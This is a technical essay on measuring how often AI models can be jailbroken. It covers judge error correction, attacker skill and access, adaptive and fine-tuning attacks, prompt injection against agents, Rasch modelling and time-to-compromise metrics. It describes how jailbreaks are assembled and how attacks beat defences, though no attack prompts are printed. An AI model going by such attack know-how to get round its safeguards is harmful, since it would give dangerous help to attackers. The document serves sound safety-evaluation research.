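| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (26.9%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 (0%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) |

If a system never commits a violation, α is zero and the formula reduces to *r* = FPR. This judge would therefore report a violation rate of about 2.3% for a perfectly safe system, and about 3.0% for a system that truly fails 1% of the time. In the sample, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 2% and Claude Opus 4.7 a rate of 0%, although the human reviewers found no violations by either. Without correction, differences this small are not a sound basis for ranking models, even with no sampling error.

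The validation has its own weaknesses. The second look covered only cases where the judge and the first human label disagreed, so it could not find cases where both were wrong. The first human labels also included five violations by GPT-5.5 that the judge did not flag, and the second look reclassified all five as harmless.

How FAR.AI chose the responses matters more. For Gemini and Grok, it selected 400 so that the judge had flagged about half. The human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 194 flags, but they also found 58 violations among the 206 responses the judge had passed. Suppose the judge had flagged only 10% of all responses in the full test, and the sampled responses were typical. The judge would then have missed violations in about 25% of all responses and caught them in fewer than 10%. Its miss rate would be about 72% instead of 24%, and its false positive rate about 0.5%. So the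 published error rates may not apply to a test in which most attacks fail.

A high miss rate can also lower FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the judge misses 23.6% of violations, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%. In biology, where the judge missed a third, it would score about 67% and would usually fall short of the threshold. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, although it found ten for Grok 4.3 using the same judge.

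Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but say the error rates are similar enough across models not to affect comparisons. That is reasonable for Gemini and Grok. For Claude and GPT, the sample contained no violations, so it can't show how many the judge would miss.

### Correcting for the judge

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for *r* can be solved for the true rate:

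α = (*r* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flags expected if every output were harmless, and the denominator scales up the rest to allow for missed violations.

Correcting for FAR.AI's published error rates raises an observed violation rate of 30% to 37% but leaves 10% almost unchanged, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The correction matters more at low rates. Observed rates of 3% and 5% become 0.9% and 3.6%, so a model that looked less than twice as safe as another now looks about four times as safe. But FAR.AI's 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 1.1% to 4.4%. With a false positive rate of 4.4%, the observed 5% becomes 0.8% and the observed 3% becomes negative.

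A violation rate can't be negative, so a corrected rate below zero usually means that the estimate of the judge's false positive rate is wrong or that chance has produced unusually few flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to study AI reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero, but a zero produced this way isn't evidence that there were no violations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one judge's specificity (1 − FPR) from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover violations from an observed rate of zero.

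The correction also fails when the judge is weak, because dividing by a small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator. The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's *J* and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. FAR.AI's judge has a *J* of about 0.74, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes about 1.4 points, whereas with a *J* of 0.1 it would become ten points.

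Comparisons are especially risky if testers measure the judge's errors on one model and apply them to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology exam questions, where the true answers are known. One model, Gemma 3, was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, Qwen 2.5. The judge had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

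Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It takes the rate in a human-labelled sample of the model's own outputs and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on the labelled sample. The fraction shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a very poor judge the estimate stays close to the human-labelled rate. In the biology test, this method put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of five. Fiedler advises testers to report *J* for each model and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models.

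A simpler remedy works for red-team tests with few flags. If a judge flags 2% of 10,000 responses, people can read all 200 and remove the false positives. They also need to read a random sample of the responses the judge passed to learn about the violations it missed.

### Refusal, partial help and usable help

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but people also need to agree on how much help makes an answer a violation. The loosest common rule counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a violation. A stricter rule counts only answers that give at least partial help, and an even stricter one counts only answers that give help an attacker could use.

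*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rates responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counts level 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 includes answers with some relevant information but incomplete instructions or heavy caveats. Incorrect answers can also count, because the labels measure whether the model tried to comply. FAR.AI's human labellers were stricter. They required specific guidance that served the attacker's original goal and, for technical requests, enough detail for an expert to check. Both rules are reasonable, but the same vague, incomplete answer could be a violation in one study and not in the other, so the two rates measure different things.

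The rule for counting violations can greatly change the rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* scored attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. They ranked first of eight under the first rule and last under the second. Of 50 answers checked from one of the tested models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

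Judges also differ in which responses they flag, not only in how strict they are. In the same study, a third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attacks a 62.7% success rate, far above the model judge's 2.7%. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the classifier found no successes, while the model judge found a 37.3% success rate. *Escaping Alignment* scored the same 12 million responses with two judges, which flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of them. Only 0.12% were flagged by both. The judge that flagged more overall therefore passed more than half of the responses the other flagged, so no conversion factor can turn one judge's rate into the other's.

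Some comparisons hold even when the judge changes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that two judges gave the same stored answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash success rates of 79% and 68%. The judges in its tests disagreed about answers that contained the working structure of an attack without the harmful part. But the rate fell by 47 points between two conditions of the experiment, whichever judge was used. A difference between two rates measured in one study can be more reliable than either rate alone, if the judge makes similar errors in both conditions.

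### Human checks and panels of judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the largest set of human labels among these studies, covering 6,642 responses to attacks on four open models. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts give 22% harmful.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate became the weakest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

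This result may not hold for all red-team outputs, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The remaining cases were unusually hard, which helps explain why judges did worse here than FAR.AI's judge, which agreed with people 89% of the time. The labels also can't show how many violations the first judge missed, so multiplying by the confirmed share corrects only for false positives.

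Some testers use several judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) sends each candidate success to five models from different companies and counts it only if at least four classify it as harmful. If each judge caught 80% of violations, wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers and erred independently, this rule would cut false positives to about 3 in 100,000 harmless answers but raise the miss rate from 20% to 26%. The panel receives only answers that a faster scorer has flagged, so it can't recover violations that the scorer missed.

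The main weakness of a panel of judges is that their errors may not be independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and that their averaged scores did not clearly match human ratings. A panel's verdicts therefore need human checks as much as a single judge's do.

### Whether jailbroken answers are competent

A model may comply with a harmful request and still give a bad answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's usefulness by up to 91%, and that more capable models did no better. If that were still true, many apparent violations would be of little use to an attacker.

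More recent evidence, however, suggests that strong models keep most of their capabilities when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost only 7.7%. One reason is that many jailbreaks disguised the request in ways that weaker models struggled to decode.

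The questions were multiple-choice, and losses were larger on those that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. So a judge that checks only for compliance may still overstate how much usable help an attacker gets with long tasks.

The definition of a violation matters when comparing a weak model with a strong one. If Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both complied with 20% of harmful requests, they would have the same violation rate under a rule that counts any compliance as a violation. But Opus knows more and loses less of its ability when jailbroken, so its violations would probably be more dangerous.

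## The attacker's skill and access

Two studies can use the same goals, judge and number of attempts and still report different violation rates for the same model because different people or programs attacked it. In FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026, for example, the testers kept the goals and the judge fixed and changed only how they chose the attacks.

### Random and expert attacks on the same models

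Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the developers' own APIs, with whatever safeguards the developers had in place. They tested 72 goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

The team collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each jailbreak combines one of 23 core strategies with optional extras, which allows more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,500 of them: 1,000 drawn at random by a program and 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer, based on which components had worked in the past. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the red-teamer couldn't build all 500 around a single favourite.

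Running every combination on all 360 goals against four models would have taken about 2.2 million attempts. The team instead screened the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each combination faced 8 goals in the domain and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new goals and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 goals. Those that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as universal jailbreaks.

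This saves a lot of money and rejects few effective jailbreaks. A jailbreak with a 75% chance of success on each goal would fail the first stage less than 3% of the time.

The results below count combinations that were universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Random combinations | Expert's combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
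| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Timm and colleagues write that the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random attempts did. That figure compares raw counts, even though the expert had half as many tries. The expert's success rate was 12 times the random rate for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. These rates are the share of combinations that worked, so the expert's 77% rate for Grok doesn't mean that Grok complied with 77% of harmful requests.

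The choice of attacker also changes how far apart the two models seem. Grok's rate is 3.5 times Gemini's with random attacks, but only 1.7 times with the expert's attacks.

The expert did better partly by leaving out components that did nothing or made an attack weaker, which the random combinations often included. The expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains, the average success rates of expert and random attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random attacks were therefore enough to show where each model was weakest, but they greatly understated how weak it was.

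### What the leaderboard leaves unknown

FAR.AI publishes confidence intervals for these results, but they account only for chance variation in which combinations the testers tried. They don't include differences between experts, which can't be estimated from a sample of one expert.

That difference may be large. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking language models. The median user made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698. About 41% of users solved no challenges. Experienced professionals surely vary less than Crucible's users, but FAR.AI's data don't show whether a second expert would have scored 40% or 95% against Grok.

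The expert also used only components from FAR.AI's kit and didn't tailor the combinations to any model or domain, constraints that a real attacker would ignore. Timm and colleagues expect that tailoring would have produced even more universal jailbreaks.

The random set probably doesn't represent a novice well. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the headline figures, including the estimated dollar cost of a jailbreak, as assuming a "low-effort attacker". But a novice without the kit couldn't assemble a thousand combinations, and would be more likely to copy a jailbreak that had already worked for someone else.

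The largest gap is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's answers, because running them for so many combinations and goals would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission probably makes the bad results for Grok and Gemini look milder than they are. It matters more for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because an adaptive attacker might have found universal jailbreaks where the static attacks found none.

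### Static and adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

For several of the defences, the researchers compared a fixed attack with an automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out office tasks. In the search, a language model proposed an attack, received feedback on how the target had responded, and revised the attack, with up to 800 queries per scenario. These are some of the results:

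| Target | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of seven added defences, so it couldn't show whether the defences helped. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence, which suggests that only some of them helped.

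Adaptation doesn't explain the whole increase. The fixed attack was a single template, while the search could try hundreds of variations, and an attacker with 800 attempts will succeed more often than one with a single attempt even if it learns nothing along the way. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by giving one attacking model the same number of queries to the target either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could learn from each answer. The sequence had the higher success rate, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

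### People and automated attackers

Studies disagree about whether people or programs are the stronger attackers, partly because they count people differently.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares the best result from a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The crowd's perfect score is therefore due in large part to its size.

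Mulla and colleagues found the opposite. When users relied at least partly on automation, they eventually solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only manually. The 22-point difference can't be attributed to automation alone, because users who write scripts are probably more skilled or more determined than those who don't. The researchers also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the automated group included the users who had tried hardest.

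More recently, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. Wallace and colleagues compared it with human red-teamers on prompt-injection scenarios from a late 2025 contest, always with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and the humans on 13%.

The human figure appears to be the average success rate of attacks that people wrote for the contest, which is much easier to beat than the best participant's results. Most individual submissions also failed in Nasr and colleagues' contest, although the participants together broke everything. GPT-Red had practised on OpenAI's earlier models, so it may have been unusually well prepared for this target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. Still, the gap is so large that automated attackers now seem clearly stronger than the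 typical contest participant, at least on familiar kinds of scenario, though it remains unclear whether they are stronger than the best people.

### Access to the target

An attacker's success also depends on what the attacker can see and control. Wallace and colleagues measured this using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the attacker. It did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write one attack without querying the target, and much better when it could test its ideas on the target first. A report that described the attacker only as "GPT-5.5" would omit the difference in access that explains these results.

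Attackers also succeed more often when they know how the defence works. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, looks for prompt injections by running the agent a second time without the user's original request and comparing the actions from the two runs. Against a Llama 3.3 model with this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON worked and 95% with full knowledge of its design and code. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the design, since secrets leak. A company with an unpublished safeguard could reasonably report both rates, as long as it labels them.

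Some testers have more access than any outsider would. GPT-Red sometimes had access to the target's entire run and the probabilities it had assigned to each word. In one set of tests, OpenAI also left out the protections that surround the model in its products, and Wallace and colleagues warn that this makes the success rate higher than real attackers would achieve. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to learn how much the model itself resists, but it doesn't measure how much the product resists.

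Attackers have the most access when they have the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. They can then run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Some developers of closed models also let customers retrain, or fine-tune, a model through a paid service. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that attackers could get harmful answers from models by DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by fine-tuning them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. If testers attack an open-weight model only through its developer's website, they may badly underestimate what an attacker with a downloaded copy could do.

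### When nearly every attack works

An attacker's skill makes no difference when the target is easy enough. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but three attacks that needed little skill succeeded 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of the time. Across all the domains tested, success rates ranged from 98% to 100%. One of the attacks was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

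A brilliant attacker could improve on these results by at most two percentage points, so the test can't distinguish brilliant attackers from beginners. It can't distinguish systems well either. If another model also failed 99% of the time against an expert but resisted nearly everything beginners tried, it would be much safer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in ordinary use, yet the two would look the same in the expert's results.

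The opposite problem arises when the attacks are too weak. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran published benchmark attacks on four models and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. The other three scored 99.5 or 100, so the attacks were too weak to rank them. A reader who saw only Ubicloud's score for DeepSeek would hardly guess that a jailbreak copied from social media could defeat DeepSeek's safeguards every time, as FAR.AI found. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different goals and judges.

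### Describing the attacker

The easiest improvement is for testers to describe their attackers in detail. "Expert" is vague, and readers learn more from knowing which systems the person has attacked before, how often the attacks succeeded, and how well the person knows the harm domain and the target. For an automated attacker, the equivalent details are the model and version, its budget, and the targets it was trained on.

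*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes its attackers in some detail. The developer's security team grouped its attacks into basic, intermediate and advanced. For the advanced group, it named the attacking model (DeepSeek-V3.2), the judge and the limit of 20 conversational turns. Other testers could set up a similar attacker from that description. The sophistication of a technique is an imperfect guide to skill, though. FAR.AI's random program and its expert drew on the same components, but their success rates differed by a factor of at least 12.

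### Estimating skill and difficulty together

A more ambitious solution is to estimate the attacker's skill and the target's difficulty from the same data. Psychologists do this with exam results, where a high mark could mean a good student or an easy exam. In the Rasch model, the simplest version of what they call item response theory, the probability that attacker *a* succeeds against target *t* is

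*P*(*a* breaks *t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₐ − βₜ))

Here θₐ is the attacker's skill and βₜ is the target's difficulty. If they are equal, the attacker succeeds half the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve on a different scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Since the odds equal e^(θₐ − βₜ), the ratio between an attacker's odds against two targets depends only on the targets' difficulties, so it should be the same for every attacker.

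FAR.AI's results fit this surprisingly well. With random attacks, the odds of finding a universal jailbreak were 0.067 for Grok and 0.018 for Gemini, a ratio of 3.7. With the expert's attacks, the odds were 3.35 and 0.86, a ratio of 3.9. The ratio of the models' success rates varied much more, from 3.5 with random attacks to 1.7 with the expert's.

Given both random rates and the expert's 77% against Grok, the model predicts that the expert would succeed 48% of the time against Gemini, close to the actual 46.2%. Some of this accuracy is luck, because the random rate for Gemini is based on only 18 successes, and sampling error could have put the prediction anywhere from about 35% to 61%.

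Neither attacker succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model can only give a minimum difficulty for each. A single difficulty for each AI model may also be too crude. The expert found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none in biology, so testers would do better to estimate difficulty separately for each domain.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to predict success without first measuring anyone's skill at attacking. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. For each pair, they calculated the capability gap δ, which is the difference between the two models' log-odds of answering a question correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their median fit was

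ln(odds of success) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

If the attacker and the target are equally capable, this gives a success rate of about 31%. It rises to 72% when δ is 1 and falls to 7% when δ is −1. (Success here means at least one success in up to 25 attempts, using the best of several attack methods.)

However, general capability is an incomplete measure of both an attacker's skill and a target's difficulty. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their test scores, and Panfilov and colleagues left all four out of the median fit. Davies reports that a model's capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues also warned that special training might make a model a far better attacker than expected from its general capability. GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, seems to be an example. It succeeded in far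 more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did with the same kind of access. It is safer to estimate an attacker's skill from actual attacks.

Even then, one number may not describe an attacker. The Rasch model implies that an attacker who does better than a rival against one target will do better against all of them. Cisco (2026) found that switching from single-message attacks to whole conversations lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite but raised it by 55 points against Gemini 3 Pro. No single ranking of the two kinds of attack fits both results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) similarly found that some hacking challenges were hard for people and manageable for AI agents, while others were the reverse, so people and automated attackers probably need separate scales.

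### Attacking a reference model

Joint estimates also require some overlap between tests. If one team attacks only model X and another attacks only model Y, a higher success rate against X could mean a better team or a weaker model, and no formula can separate the two explanations. The teams can solve this by attacking a shared reference model, a fixed model that others have already measured.

Suppose that one team breaks its own model, X, on 20% of goals, and a second team breaks its own model, Y, on 20% as well. The first team also breaks a reference model on 50% of goals, while the second team breaks it on 20%. Under the Rasch model, X is harder to break than the reference model, because the first team's odds of success fall from 1 to 0.25. Y is exactly as hard to break as the reference model. X and Y have the same violation rate only because the first team is better at attacking. Any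 one team's odds of breaking Y would be four times its odds of breaking X.

The comparison works only if each team uses the same goals, judge, access and number of attempts on the reference model as on its own target. The reference model also has to stay the same, so a downloaded open-weight model is better than a hosted one, whose safeguards the developer can change without telling anyone.

The reference model should be neither too hard nor too easy to attack. In the Rasch model, the information each attempt gives about difficulty is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. This product is 0.25 at a 50% success rate but only about 0.01 at 99%, so testers would need about 25 times as many attempts to measure difficulty equally precisely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore be a poor reference model for almost anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have suited FAR.AI's expert, who succeeded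 46% of the time, but not the random program, which succeeded 1.8% of the time. A small set of reference models of varying difficulty would serve more teams. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to test questions. It looks for questions that a model passes about half the time, and uses a panel of reference models to put new questions on an existing scale.

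Training can distort the comparison. An attacker that has practised on the reference model will look more skilled than it is against other models, and a target that has trained on one attacker's methods will look harder to attack than it is for other attackers. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model. The result is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence about a new attacker with different methods.

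Testers also need to control how attackers divide their effort between the systems being compared. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants attacked models with and without a defence, not knowing which was which. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 28.8% of submissions without the Spotlighting defence and 43.7% with it. Five of the six models also appeared easier to break with another defence, PromptGuard, than without it. The defences could have backfired, but the contest's scoring may also explain these results. Participants earned more for shorter attacks, so many of them probably kept submitting variations after their first success, and may have done this more in one version than in the other. A team that uses a reference model can avoid this problem by attacking the reference model and the tested model in random order, with the same number of attempts at each goal.

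## Measuring effort in time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has attacked. Measuring only whether experts can break a system would therefore give all these systems the same result, even though the time the experts needed varied widely. In one pair of tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they needed ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for the other. Computer-security researchers faced the same problem decades earlier, and some began to measure time-to-compromise, the attacker time needed to break a system for the first time.

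### Why a yes or no was not enough

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) wanted to know how much a set of fixes had reduced the risk to an industrial control system. Security reviews usually listed recommendations without estimating how much each would help.

McQueen and colleagues considered two simple measures. One assumes that a determined attacker will get in if there is any known vulnerability. By that measure the fixes had achieved nothing, because the most exposed component still had 11 of its 19 serious vulnerabilities. The other counts vulnerabilities, which had fallen by 42% on that component and 86% across the whole system. The researchers thought the first measure too pessimistic and the second too optimistic, because an attacker needs only one vulnerability but may take longer to find one when there are fewer.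 Estimating the attacker's time accounts for both facts. It also works for a system with no known vulnerabilities, which may still have unknown ones.

### Students breaking into a computer system

The best-known early data come from Jonsson and Olovsson's *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997). They invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what the students did throughout. In a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), they divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers succeed rarely and mostly by luck. In the standard attack phase, they try known methods and succeed much more often. Once those methods run out, attackers enter the innovative phase and have to invent new ones, so successes become rare again.

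During the standard phase, the times between breaches roughly followed an exponential distribution. This is the pattern expected if attackers have a constant success rate per hour, λ. The chance of no success in *t* hours is then

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

and the average wait is 1/λ. McQueen and colleagues cite an average of about four hours for a team of two students, which would make λ 0.25 per hour. A team would have a 37% chance of going four hours without a breach and a 14% chance of going eight. A constant rate also has no memory. A team that has already failed for eight hours should expect to need another four, the same as a team that has just started.

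However, the success rate is constant only in the middle phase of the attack. It is lower in the first phase, while the attackers are learning, and in the last, when they have run out of known methods. A two-hour experiment may cover little more than the first phase, while a long one may include many hours of the last. Dividing total successes by total hours would therefore give different rates for the same attackers and the same system.

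Even the four-hour average is ambiguous. McQueen and colleagues could not tell whether it meant four hours in total or four hours for each team member, which would be eight person-hours. They "somewhat arbitrarily" chose eight hours for their own model.

### The time-to-compromise model

McQueen and colleagues estimate time-to-compromise from the number of known vulnerabilities on a component and the attacker's skill. A more skilled attacker has more exploits (working methods of using a vulnerability) ready and can find or write exploits for a larger share of vulnerabilities. The model averages over three situations.

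1. The attacker already has a suitable exploit. The probability of this is *P*₁ = 1 − e^(−*vm*/*k*), where *v* is the number of vulnerabilities on the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and *k* is the number of known vulnerabilities in a public database, 9,447 at the time. The break-in takes an average of *t*₁ = 1 working day.
2. The attacker has no suitable exploit, but can find or write one. The attacker picks vulnerabilities at random and spends an average of 5.8 days on each, so the average time, *t*₂, is 5.8 days multiplied by the expected number of tries.
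3. The attacker can't use any of the known vulnerabilities and has to wait for a new one or discover it. If *f* is the share of vulnerabilities that the attacker can use, the average time is *t*₃ = (1/*f* − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days. The 30.42 days is the average interval between new vulnerabilities.

The chance that none of the known vulnerabilities is usable is *u* = (1 − *f*)^*v*. The expected time-to-compromise is therefore

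*T* = *P*₁*t*₁ + (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *u*)*t*₂ + (1 − *P*₁)*u t*₃

Take an expert attacking the component before the fixes. With 450 exploits and 19 vulnerabilities, *P*₁ is 0.60. The model assumes that experts can use every vulnerability, so *u* is zero and the second situation needs only one try. The expected time is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. After the fixes, with 11 vulnerabilities left, *P*₁ falls to 0.41 and the expected time rises to 3.8 days. These are the team's estimates for all four skill levels:

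| Attacker | Exploits ready | Usable share | 19 vulnerabilities | 11 vulnerabilities | None known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

Removing eight of the 19 vulnerabilities adds less than a day to the time an expert needs, while removing all 19 adds 18 days. Before any are removed, a novice needs about 19 times as long as an expert.

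### Problems with the model

Many of the inputs are guesses. The novice's 50 exploits are the number available on a public website, but the team assumed that the number grows quickly with skill. The usable shares come from one expert's assessment of 20 vulnerabilities, so the novice's 15% represents three of them. McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated the estimates and that exploits are not spread evenly over vulnerabilities, although the formula for *P*₁ assumes they are.

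The mathematics has problems too. In *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018) set out to correct the metric's mathematical and methodological shortcomings while keeping it simple enough for practical use. They replaced the four skill levels with a continuous scale based on a beta distribution. In the original model, a novice who can use 15% of 19 vulnerabilities can use 2.85 of them, but the formula for the expected number of tries counts whole vulnerabilities. The novice figures in the table also seem to be wrong, because the published formula gives about 34 and 51 days instead of 55.5 and 79.1.

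Another error, more relevant to AI testing, is in how McQueen and colleagues calculate the wait for a new vulnerability. They assume that vulnerabilities appear at a constant rate, but then subtract half the average interval because an attacker starts, on average, halfway through it. That would be correct if vulnerabilities arrived on a fixed schedule. With a constant random rate, the expected wait for the next one is the full 30.42 days, whenever the attacker starts. An expert facing a component with no known vulnerabilities would then need about 36 days, not 21.

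A constant success rate applies only to the third situation. In the first, the team assumes that every attack succeeds within five days, and in the second, the success rate starts at zero and rises as the attacker works. The average daily success rate across all attackers falls to a low level by two weeks, because those with a ready exploit break in early and those still trying are mostly waiting for a new vulnerability.

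Later researchers kept the idea but put less weight on the exact numbers. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* divides a network into zones, models the attacker's path through them, and produces an interval for comparing designs. Intervals are helpful when the inputs are this uncertain.

### Observed compromise times

Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the constant-rate assumption on all the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A constant rate would produce exponentially distributed times, but other distributions fitted significantly better. The best fit was a Pareto distribution for the time to the first intrusion and a log-normal distribution for the times between intrusions. Later intrusions on the same computer also tended to follow more quickly.

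Under a Pareto distribution, the rate of first intrusions falls in inverse proportion to time. A computer that has gone 200 days without an intrusion has half the daily risk of one that has gone 100. Under a log-normal distribution, the rate rises at first and then falls.

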